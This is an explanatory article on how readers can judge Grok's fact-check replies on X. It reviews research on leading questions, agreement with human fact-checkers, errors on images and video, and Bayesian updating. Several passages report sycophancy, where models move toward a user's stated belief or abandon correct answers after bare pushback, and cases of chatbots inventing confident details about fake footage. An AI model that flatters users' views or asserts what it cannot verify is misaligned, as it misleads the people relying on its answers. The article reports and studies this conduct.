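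Grok can search before it answers, so "searches show" may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the phrase whether the search found a court record or forty posts repeating the same rumour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, makes a related distinction between phrases, which can suggest that outside evidence exists, and links, which let readers inspect it. Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer may produce neither a sign of outside evidence nor a way to inspect it, because the request goes back to the system that made the claim. A better follow-up is "Where does it say that?", which at least asks for something the reader can open.

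### Why people tag the chatbot

Several people asking Grok about a post is only weak evidence that the post is doubtful, because about a quarter of the requests in Wack and Warren's sample were rhetorical or asked nothing. An LLM classified each request using the post and the request but not Grok's answer, under instructions to count a seriously worded question about an obvious joke as rhetorical. Among posts that Grok judged either true or false, the share judged true rose only slightly, from 51.4% to 53.2%, when the insincere requests were left out.

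Sincere or not, many requests are moves in an argument. Mei and colleagues read about a thousand exchanges in context to work out what roles users gave Grok, and then had an LLM assign one role to each of 41,735 exchanges. Three of the roles involve disputes:

- As truth arbiter (11.2%), Grok decides a contested question, such as whether an image is AI-generated.
- As advocate (19.4%), it supplies support for the requester's side.
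- As adversary (12.2%), it takes a position against a user, who often argues back.

Together the three make up 42.8% of exchanges, and advocate is the most common. Requests for an advocate often begin with phrases like "isn't it the case that", but others look neutral. One user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", and only then asked how it applied to people mentioned in a birthday book made for Jeffrey Epstein. When the researchers coded exchanges by hand, they often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or support for an argument, so bystanders will probably misjudge this sometimes too.

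A one-sided answer can be accurate and still mislead. Another user repeatedly asked Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. Even if every name on such a list were correct, it would not show how the campaigners' death rate compared with anyone else's. The user asked only about campaigners who had died, so readers need to look at the question as well as the answer.

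### What leading questions and pressure do to the answer

Language models tend to move towards a view the user has stated, which researchers call sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured it on about 42,000 factual questions with short, definite answers. They put each question to 14 openly available models with no suggested answer, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and varied how the user phrased the suggestion. Every model did worst when the suggestion was wrong. The phrasing that reduced accuracy most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, presented the wrong answer as a shared belief: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert reduced accuracy by 16 points. The user's own claim to be an expert made little difference, and neither did telling the model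 not to let the user down with a wrong answer.

Wrong suggestions swayed larger models less, so they may have less effect on a leading commercial chatbot. The models tested also answered from memory, whereas Grok can search.

A question can also contain an assumption without stating an opinion. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question's assumptions changed, even with the same evidence. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers tested seven models on false statements from academic subjects, either asking directly whether a statement was true or taking it for granted in a request for study resources or papers. Most models objected less often when a request assumed the statement was true. Across all seven, 65.3% of replies to those requests contained any objection, and 29.4% mixed objection with praise or agreement.

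The wording of the objection also affected readers' beliefs. The same researchers showed some of these replies to 300 people, who rated each false statement before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered belief. Even then, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% when the reply hinted at the error, for example by calling the claim an oversimplification. Among Chinese speakers, ratings changed significantly only when the reply first agreed and then hinted. The replies averaged nearly 47 lines, so a correction is probably easier to spot in one of Grok's short posts. Still, when a reply in English calls a claim "an oversimplification", it may mean that the claim is false.

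People on X often end a question with "right?", but this doesn't always make a model more likely to agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Compared with a neutral question, "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average, and newer models tended to resist it more. With Grok, it raised agreement by 5 and 11 points in two earlier versions but lowered it by 3 points in version 4.7. But when users said they had already settled on Luna before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average. Ending with "maybe?" also drew far more agreement than "right?". Seo and colleagues found the opposite for facts, where an unsure user swayed the models least. Their result is the better guide to fact-checks, but together the two studies suggest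 that readers should look for a stated belief as well as a leading "right?".

Chatbots can also abandon a correct answer when users disagree with it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed. This can happen even when the objection contains no argument. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), researchers used only questions that three small models had shown they could answer, then objected without giving a reason. One model abandoned 0.8% of its correct answers, another 10.7% and the third 38.6%. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), such objections make models abandon correct answers but do not fix wrong ones, and asking again does not fix them either. So if Grok reverses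 itself after only "are you sure?", the first answer is usually the better one to trust. If it reverses itself after someone posts a new document, the document may be a good reason to change the verdict.

Searching the web doesn't clearly solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions using documents supplied to them. Their answers matched the truth most often when the question leaned towards it, less often when the question was neutral, and least often when the question presupposed something false. By contrast, *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that biased prompts changed about half of the documents an automated fact-checking system retrieved, but moved its final verdicts by only 0 to 4%. The reason may be that bias does less harm in the search than in the question the model answers.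 On X, the model that writes the reply sees the requester's own words.

None of these experiments tested Grok's account on X, which replies when users tag it. Mei and colleagues read many of its replies, saw little sycophancy and found that it often defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts". They did not measure a rate, but their impression is a reason not to apply the laboratory figures directly to Grok. The usual request is also close to the safest form. Wack and Warren describe the wording in their sample as almost always a bare "is this true?", but they had searched for that phrase and three similar ones, so their search would have missed most of the more loaded requests.

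Grok does not always give the same answer, even to bare questions. Of the 19,042 posts in the final sample on which it gave a true or false verdict, 233 received both. At most 4,530 of those posts can have received more than one true or false verdict, so Grok gave conflicting verdicts on at least 5% of the posts where a conflict was possible. Some of these conflicts may be errors by the LLM that coded the answers.

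For the bystander, the answer a question favors matters as much as how strongly the question is worded. If the requester plainly wants a post to be false and Grok answers that it is false, the wording may have helped produce that verdict. But the wording is no reason to discount the reply if Grok answers that the post is true despite that pressure.

### Reading two replies in order

Suppose a post claims that the city council voted last night to close every public library. One user tags Grok and asks, "is this true?" Grok answers that the claim is false and that the council's minutes show a 7–2 vote to shorten opening hours at four branches, with no closures. Another user writes, "We all know they're closing the libraries to pay for the stadium, right?" Grok answers, "Yes, reports indicate the council approved major library cuts in a budget that also funds the stadium." Both exchanges are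 invented, but the second uses the kind of vague sourcing found in most of Grok's real answers. A reader can check both answers in four steps, starting with one of the easiest.

The first step is to read the user's request, which is directly above the reply. The first user gave Grok no hint of a preferred answer. The second stated a belief, presented it as shared and added a motive, and Grok agreed, which is a reason to discount the second reply before reading further.

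Next, the reader should compare the reply with the post to work out which claim Grok answered, which takes perhaps half a minute. The first reply addresses the closures directly. The second begins with "Yes" but then describes cuts, which are not closures. It also mentions that the stadium and the cuts are in the same budget, which doesn't show that one is paying for the other. Apart from the "Yes", the second reply is compatible with the first, but a reader who stopped at that word would believe something that the rest of the sentence doesn't support.

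Checking for a named source takes only a few more seconds. The first reply cites the council's minutes, but the second refers to "reports", so the reader has nothing to open. Searching for those reports would mean starting a new fact-check, so it makes more sense to set the second reply aside.

The last step is to find the minutes and see whether they support the reply. This could take five or ten minutes, or much longer if the document is hard to find or understand. If the minutes confirm the vote and contain no closures but list five branches instead of four, the reply's verdict was right but a detail was wrong. The reader might instead find that the minutes are from the previous year or don't exist. The earlier steps would not have caught either problem, because they compare the reply only with the rest of the thread. Someone who depends on the library has good reason to check, while someone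 in another city can reasonably leave the question open.

A reader who takes only the first step learns whether the question may have biased the answer, and in which direction. That is reason enough to be wary of the second reply, but not to believe the first reply. Most of the requests under Gavin Newsom's photographs simply asked Grok whether the pictures were real or where they came from, and one of its replies still got the date wrong.

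## Checking the track record of chatbot fact-checks

To check a chatbot's track record, testers need a set of questions and a standard to judge the answers against. Some have hired fact-checkers to rate the same posts as the chatbot, while others have used rulings or news reports that were already online. The choice affects the result, because a chatbot with a search tool can find and repeat a published ruling, but not if nobody has checked the post.

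### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

The most direct test of the public accounts uses posts that people on X had asked about. *@Grok Is This True?*, in the version David Rand announced in February 2026, compared the chatbots' verdicts on 100 such posts with the ratings of human fact-checkers. Grok's account agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

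Renault and colleagues use the term "strong disagreement" when one chatbot rates a post true and the other rates it false, so the scale must have had at least one step in between. Two raters one step apart presumably counted as disagreeing, even if readers would have understood much the same thing from both.

In September 2026 the researchers, now a team of five, posted a fifth version under the title *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren, it uses 188 posts and three hired professional fact-checkers. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points in the early version to 1.4, and more than half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing with one another less often.

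This doesn't show that Grok's public account improved. The 54.5% figure covers the account's verdicts on posts from 2025. The early version also tested Grok through its application programming interface (API), which lets developers send questions directly to a model. Agreement was higher in that test and did not differ significantly from agreement between fact-checkers. The later figure looks closer to the API result than to the public one, but Wack and Warren name the model without saying how the researchers accessed it. Either way, Grok 3 dates from February 2025, and xAI has released several newer models.

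Nobody seems to have established why the public account did worse than the API. Timing may be one reason, since the account answers within minutes, when there may be little reporting to find, whereas researchers can query an API months later. If timing is the main cause, bystanders see Grok's answers when those answers are least reliable. The account also has to work out from a thread which claim "this" refers to, and it may follow different instructions. Part of the difference may also come from measurement, because researchers can ask an API for a rating on their scale but have to infer one from a public reply.

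### Why 58% agreement is not 58% accuracy

Agreement is how often two fact-checkers give the same answer, and accuracy is how often a fact-checker gives the right answer. Suppose two fact-checkers judge whether posts are true or false, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the posts and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Since there are only two possible answers, they also agree when they are both wrong, so they agree on 68% of the posts. Using 68% as an estimate of their accuracy would understate it by 12 percentage points.

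The same calculation can be reversed to estimate accuracy from agreement rates. If one rater is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If the fact-checkers in the later version were equally accurate and better than chance, each must have been right about 72% of the time to agree with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 must have been right about 68% of the time to agree with them 57.9% of the time. The same method applied to the early figures gives about 76% for the fact-checkers, 59% for Grok's public account and 65% for Perplexity's.

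On these assumptions, even a chatbot that was never wrong would have matched the later fact-checkers' verdicts only 72% of the time, because the fact-checkers themselves made mistakes. Coin flips would have matched them 50% of the time. Grok-3's 57.9% is a little over a third of the way from 50% to 72%, and it is more useful to judge it against that range than as a score out of 100.

These calculations don't provide an estimate of Grok's accuracy, because their assumptions don't quite hold. The scale had more than two steps. If it had three, and raters who erred were equally likely to pick either wrong answer, the later figures would imply that the fact-checkers were right 75% of the time and Grok-3 73%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If Grok and a fact-checker both rely on the same mistaken article, they agree but are both wrong, and the calculation overstates Grok's accuracy.

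Some of the disagreements may not be errors. Professional fact-checkers normally choose claims they think they can check, but here they had to rate posts that other people had asked about. Two careful people could reasonably give different ratings to a post with a correct figure and an unfair conclusion. Wack and Warren found something similar when they had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies by verdict. The two coders agreed on 84% of the replies overall, but on 99% of those that both had marked true or false. They only had to read Grok's verdict, not check the post, but fact-checkers may likewise disagree mostly about which posts count as "mixed". If so, Grok probably does better on plainly true or plainly false posts than its overall agreement suggests.

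### Claims that fact-checkers have already settled

Fact-checkers' published rulings allow much larger tests. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims from the archive of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact and asked them to predict its ratings. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, date from 2024 and early 2025, and did not include Grok. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models could also answer that they didn't have enough information.

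The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. For each rating, precision is how often PolitiFact agrees when the model gives that rating, and recall is how often the model agrees when PolitiFact gives it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. A perfect macro F1 is 1, but other scores can't be read as the percentage of correct answers.

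Requiring a model to give the exact rating is a harsh standard for a reader's purposes. A model that calls a "Mostly False" claim "False" gets no credit, though it would hardly mislead anyone. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% right when the experimenters reduced PolitiFact's ratings to true and false. On the six-point scale, it got between 10% and 47% right, depending on the rating.

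*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that models answering from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, gained only 0.06 on average. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, from 0.27 to about 0.77, and that of its smaller version by 0.35. Google's models did worse with search than without and almost never gave a link. The abstract describes the gains from search as moderate, but this is an average across OpenAI's search tool, which worked, and Google's, which didn't.

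Much of that gain came from looking up the answer. In 46% of its fact-checks, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had settled the claim. This is useful to readers when an old rumour resurfaces, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a claim that no one has investigated.

The models scored highest when the researchers supplied the evidence themselves. They had GPT-3.5 summarise over 24,000 PolitiFact articles and put the summaries in a database. For each claim, the system retrieved the three, six or nine closest summaries and gave them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. With six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time. Macro F1 scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o scored 0.90 with nine summaries.

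DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't quite establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model could score well by recognising the right summary and copying the rating, without weighing any evidence. Repeating the test with the verdicts removed would show how much reasoning the models can do. The result does support a narrower but still useful conclusion, that a chatbot given a fact-check of the same claim will usually report the ruling correctly.

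Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more recent models. It is the first report from a benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity, whose staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. However, chatbots repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current and gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Wales but not in England.

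An older British test had a similar result. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that during the 2024 general election, ChatGPT-4o answered 78% of questions correctly and Perplexity 83%. The rest of their answers were partly correct or false. Gemini often declined to answer questions about the election.

### Same-day news

A chatbot depends on its search to answer questions about the day's news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test that Mirac Suzgun and James Zou ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's reports by six BBC regional services and put them to six chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Grok 4 95.0%. The average for the Hindi service was 79.3%, almost ten points below the next lowest service.

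Search failures caused over 70% of the wrong answers. The model either failed to find a relevant article or answered from one on the same subject with different facts. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the model found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. When a model did find the right article, it almost always gave the right answer.

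Readers should discount the 95% accuracy figure before applying it to Grok's replies on X. The questions were multiple choice, with five options each. In a one-day check, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the article, found accuracy 16–17% lower when models had to answer without options. The BBC had also reported the answer to every question before the chatbots saw it, whereas people often ask about a post before any reliable outlet has covered the event. The test may also have favoured Grok, which cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. Claude and GPT-5 hardly ever cited it, probably because the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and some companies comply.

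For four days, the researchers also made one detail false in each question from the US and Canadian service, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Grok 4 still answered 70.0% correctly, but GPT-5 fell to 19.0%. Models that spotted more of the false details didn't always answer more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok flagged 59% and answered more questions correctly because its search often found the correct facts anyway. The researchers call these results suggestive because they tested each model on only 100 questions. The results matter for fact-checking because many misleading posts describe a real event with one detail wrong. Someone who asks Grok about such a post may get a correct account of the event and no warning about the false detail.

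Deliberate falsehoods are harder for chatbots to check, because the people who spread them also publish web pages for the chatbots' searches to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has repeatedly tested chatbots on such falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that Perplexity gave false information in 47% of its answers in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Gemini did so in 17%, up from 7% a year earlier. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, but by 2025 they answered every one, and NewsGuard blamed this change for some of the errors.

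The newest test of this kind that includes Grok dates from mid-July 2026. NewsGuard ran it for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), picking 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard's researchers asked six popular chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

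NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All other answers counted as failures, including one from Meta AI that presented a fabricated magazine report as real and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. This strict standard suits public replies, since a bystander may read only the first line, though Google objected that many of the failed answers still contained useful context. The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, if failure for a search engine means that every relevant link on its first page repeats the falsehood. A reader who distrusts Grok and searches instead is therefore not necessarily better off.

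### Images and video

In the cases that researchers have documented, Grok's public account has done worst on images and video. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, someone on X posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, said it was Tel Aviv's, and challenged users to check it with Grok. The video got more than 6.8 million views, and DFRLab found 312 replies from Grok about it. Grok called the video "likely fabricated" when the poster himself asked. But before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and about 3% more said the damage was real but placed it at another airport.

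Some of the contradictory answers came within the same minute. Grok reported that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. It also attributed the damage to a real missile attack on the airport the month before. Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of its appearance and used it 67 times to reject the video, though a few replies still called the footage real. As with the PolitiFact summaries, Grok did much better once someone else's ruling was available.

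True reports can also mislead a chatbot about an image or video. Grok accepted another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, based on accurate coverage by CBS News, CNN and others. Those outlets had confirmed the strikes, but not that this video showed them. Grok handled a text-only rumour far more consistently. In more than 170 replies, it said it could not verify the claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. These results cover a few viral posts from one week, and DFRLab sorted the rest of its 130,000 posts by topic without grading them, so the 31% is not Grok's general error rate on images. The replies also predate Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

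Other tests from that spring had similar results. DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025) tested Grok with an AI-generated picture of a burning aircraft hangar, and Grok named airports in England, Colorado and Vietnam as the location.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini neutrally worded questions about claims its reporters were checking, just before it published each article. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. All but about six of the 33 involved an image or a video. Grok mistook an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances for a real scene from an arson attack in London, and identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, and added a date and a street.

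Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. But the models were asked the same questions, so their error counts can be roughly compared. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 errors on the published list and ChatGPT in nine. The period was also unusually hard to fact-check because it included the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes manipulated content in that war as far greater in volume and reach than in earlier conflicts.

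When reporters repeated their questions after publishing, the chatbots often corrected themselves and cited the new article. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window now rejected it. But Grok still accepted as real an AI-generated video of a protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. It also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

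OpenAI and Google disputed the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API, which most people don't use, and that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. X did not respond. Google is right that two of the three Gemini models were old, but its retest is weak evidence, since by then the chatbot could find Full Fact's articles. OpenAI's point about links is stronger, because a model that can't open a picture can only guess at what it shows. Even so, a trustworthy chatbot would have declined to answer instead of supplying a street name. It is unclear how far any of this applies to Grok's account on X, because the account may receive the images directly.

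*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) gives the most recent and most encouraging evidence on images. It describes a fact-checking agent, a program in which an AI model carries out a series of steps by itself. Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, ran the agent overnight on 82 photos from X in November 2026 and judged that fewer than one person in a thousand could match the results. Many of the checks worked by tracing a photo to an older fact-check. This is one expert's opinion of a system he built and had tuned on a couple of hundred examples, and he gives no count of errors. But it suggests that Grok's trouble with pictures may come partly from how little work goes into a one-minute reply, and not only from the limits of current models.

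### What the studies support today

| Study | What it tested, and when | Main result | What a reader can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?*, early version | Public accounts of Grok and Perplexity, posts from 2025 | 54.5% and 57.7% agreement with fact-checkers, who agreed with one another 64.0% of the time | Treating one reply as weaker evidence than one fact-checker's rating |
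| Later version, as reported by Wack and Warren | Grok-3, a 2025 model, by an unstated route | 57.9% agreement, against 59.3% between fact-checkers | Knowing that a model can come close to a single fact-checker on such posts |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 15 models from 2024 and early 2025, without Grok | Macro F1 of 0.1–0.3 from memory, up to 0.90 with PolitiFact's verdicts supplied | Giving more weight to a reply that links to a fact-check of the same claim |
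| Full Fact, benchmark | Leading chatbots over ten weeks in 2026 | Mostly accurate on 22 questions, with some outdated or overgeneral answers | Checking that a rule or figure is current and applies locally |
| Stanford HAI | Grok 4 and five other chatbots, February 2026 | Grok 4 at 95.0% on multiple-choice news questions, 70.0% with a false detail added | Believing details that a major outlet has reported, less so in Hindi |
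| NPR | Six chatbots including Grok, July 2026 | About three-quarters of answers debunked state-backed falsehoods | Using a chatbot as a first step on known propaganda |
| DFRLab | Grok's public account, June 2025 | 31% of replies confirmed a fake video before a Community Note appeared | Not relying on a single reply about war footage |
| Full Fact, claim tests | Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 through APIs, from February 2026 | 39 major errors, mostly on images and video, with no error rate | Keeping that caution for 2026 models |
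| Caulfield | A purpose-built agent, November 2026 | Its maker judged 82 photo checks excellent | Expecting image checks to improve, but not assuming that Grok's replies already have |

No published study seems to have graded Grok's public account on the model it runs in December 2026. A newer model may well read images better and search more thoroughly, but the account has to answer quickly, using whatever reporting exists at the time. To capture this, a test would have to collect the replies as Grok posts them and have fact-checkers rate the same posts after the facts are established. The September version used 188 posts and three fact-checkers, so repeating it would not be expensive.

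## Turning a chatbot's verdict into a degree of belief

A reader who knows roughly how accurate a chatbot is still has to decide how much one verdict should change her mind. That depends partly on how likely the post seemed before the chatbot replied. Football clubs often sell players, so a post about a sale is plausible even before Grok confirms it. If Grok confirms that a club has sold its stadium to a rival, she should probably stay doubtful, even if Grok is equally accurate about both kinds of claim.

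Three quantities are enough to work this out. The prior is the probability she gives to the post being true before she sees the verdict. If she knows nothing about the post, she can start from the base rate, the share of true posts among those that people ask about. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the verdict is as evidence. It is the probability that the chatbot would give this verdict if the post were true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the post were false. A verdict that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her mind, however confident it sounds.

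### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, combines the prior with the likelihood ratio. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, since the claim is true in four cases for every one in which it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Suppose a chatbot gives the verdict "true" to 80% of true posts and 20% of false ones. Its "true" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which means it multiplies the reader's odds that the post is true by 4. A reader who thought the post was as likely to be true as false starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who gave it a 10% chance of being true starts at 1 to 9 and ends at 4 to 9, which is 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. The verdict about triples her degree of belief, but she should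 still think the post is probably false.

Out of 1,000 posts like the second reader's, 100 are true and 900 are false. The chatbot rates 80 of the true posts and 180 of the false ones "true", so only 80 of its 260 "true" verdicts are right. It is as accurate as before, but there are many more false posts for it to rate "true" by mistake.

If this chatbot always answers "true" or "false", its "false" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or a quarter. That lowers a 50% prior to 20%, and a 90% prior to 69%.

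Bayes' rule fits the total evidence view because it combines the verdict with the reader's own reasons, but the reader has to avoid counting the same reason twice. Suppose she already believes a post because she read a CNN report, and Grok then confirms the post by citing that report. She would have expected Grok to do so whether or not CNN was right, so for her the verdict's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

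### How many questioned posts are true

Wack and Warren's data give the best starting point for a base rate. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% true. The share ranged from 49.4% for posts about religion and identity to 58.3% for those about science and climate. It was a little lower for popular posts, at 49.1% in the fifth with the most likes and 54.9% in the fifth with the fewest. The public seems to expect something similar. When Wack and Warren had a survey firm ask 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true", the median guess was in the 45% to 54% range.

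But the share of posts that Grok calls true can differ from the share that are true. The chatbot in the example would call 20% of posts true even if all of them were false, and only 80% if all of them were true. If *b* is the base rate, it calls 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) of all posts true, which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6*b*. Setting this equal to 0.514 gives *b* = (0.514 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or about 52%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the derivation.

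The correction is small here because the assumed errors are symmetrical and the share is close to half, but it can be large with other error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If Grok made errors at those rates, the base rate would be (0.514 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 36%. Wack and Warren's 51.4% is compatible with both sets of error rates, but Grok's "true" verdicts would be right 81% of the time under the first set and 62% under the second.

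The correction also becomes unstable when a chatbot is bad at telling true posts from false ones, because it divides by the gap between the two rates. If the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.6, an error of one percentage point in the share of "true" verdicts becomes an error of ten points in the base rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the gap is small, error rates that don't fit the case can severely bias the estimate. If there is no gap, the verdicts contain no information about the base rate.

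Wack and Warren made their own correction, using a Perplexity search model as the standard. They counted each request separately, which lowered the share judged true to 46.9% because the posts Grok judged false drew more requests. They then adjusted for how often Perplexity had confirmed Grok's verdicts in a sample, which raised the share to 50.2%, with a 95% interval from 46.3% to 54.3%. That interval doesn't account for Perplexity's mistakes.

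For a reader with no opinion about a post, 50% is therefore a reasonable prior, though it may be a little high. About 11.5% of the questioned posts had disappeared by the time Wack and Warren collected them in August 2026, and people may be more likely to delete false posts than true ones. A reader who knows something about the poster or subject should start from that instead.

### What each verdict is worth

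The same check makes it possible to estimate likelihood ratios for Grok itself. Perplexity's model judged whether the central claim of each sampled post was accurate, without seeing Grok's answer. Among the posts it could resolve, it accepted the central claim of 84.2% of those Grok had called true, 20.2% of those Grok had called false, and 59.9% of those that had received a mixed verdict. Across all the posts Grok answered, 40.0% of its verdicts were true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed. Putting these figures together, leaving out the few declined verdicts and treating Perplexity as always right, gives roughly the following:

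| Grok's verdict | Given to accurate posts | Given to inaccurate posts | Likelihood ratio | A 50% prior becomes | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 63% | 14% | 4.5 | 82% | 33% |
| Mixed | 22% | 18% | 1.25 | 56% | 12% |
| False | 14% | 68% | 0.21 | 17% | 2% |

The ratio of 4.5 is close to the 4 in the example but probably too high, because the two models may share some errors. Grok-3's agreement with fact-checkers suggested an accuracy of about 68%, which would give a likelihood ratio of only about 2 and raise a 50% prior to 68%.

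A mixed verdict should hardly change a reader's belief in a post's central claim. Perplexity accepted the central claim of most posts that received mixed verdicts, so readers shouldn't take "partly true" to mean "false." A mixed verdict is more useful if the reader divides the post into separate claims. If a post credits a governor with a fall in crime, for example, Grok may confirm the fall but find no evidence that the governor caused it. The reader can then be more confident that crime fell, but no more confident than before that the governor caused it.

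Declined verdicts are harder to interpret, because nobody seems to have measured whether Grok declines more often on false posts. They may also be more common than the 2% in Wack and Warren's data. Of the 100 replies that two people also coded, the LLM counted one as declined, while one person counted seven and the other six.

How much a failure to verify a claim should change a reader's belief depends on the claim. Reporters would normally cover a bridge collapse in a large city within the hour. Suppose a chatbot fails to verify 5% of true claims of this sort and 20% of false ones. Its "I can't confirm this" would then have a likelihood ratio of a quarter, the same as the "false" verdict in the first example. But if the claim is about what two senators said over dinner, a search would probably find nothing whether or not it was true, so the reader should believe it as much as she did before.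 Her belief also shouldn't change when Grok doesn't reply because demand is high.

### What a second chatbot adds

Some readers check Grok's verdict by looking for a reply from Perplexity in the same thread. If the two chatbots' errors were independent, a second "true" verdict would be as strong evidence as the first. Two verdicts that each had a likelihood ratio of 4 would have a combined ratio of 16, which would raise a 50% prior to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

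Now suppose the second chatbot copies the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise. After a first "true" verdict, it also answers "true" for 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of true posts and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of false ones. The second verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. The two verdicts have a combined ratio of 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the reader should be about 86% confident that the post is true.

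If the second chatbot disagrees, it can't have copied, so its verdict counts in full. In this example, a "true" and a "false" cancel out exactly and return the reader to her prior. When one source may be copying another, a second verdict is therefore more informative if it disagrees than if it agrees.

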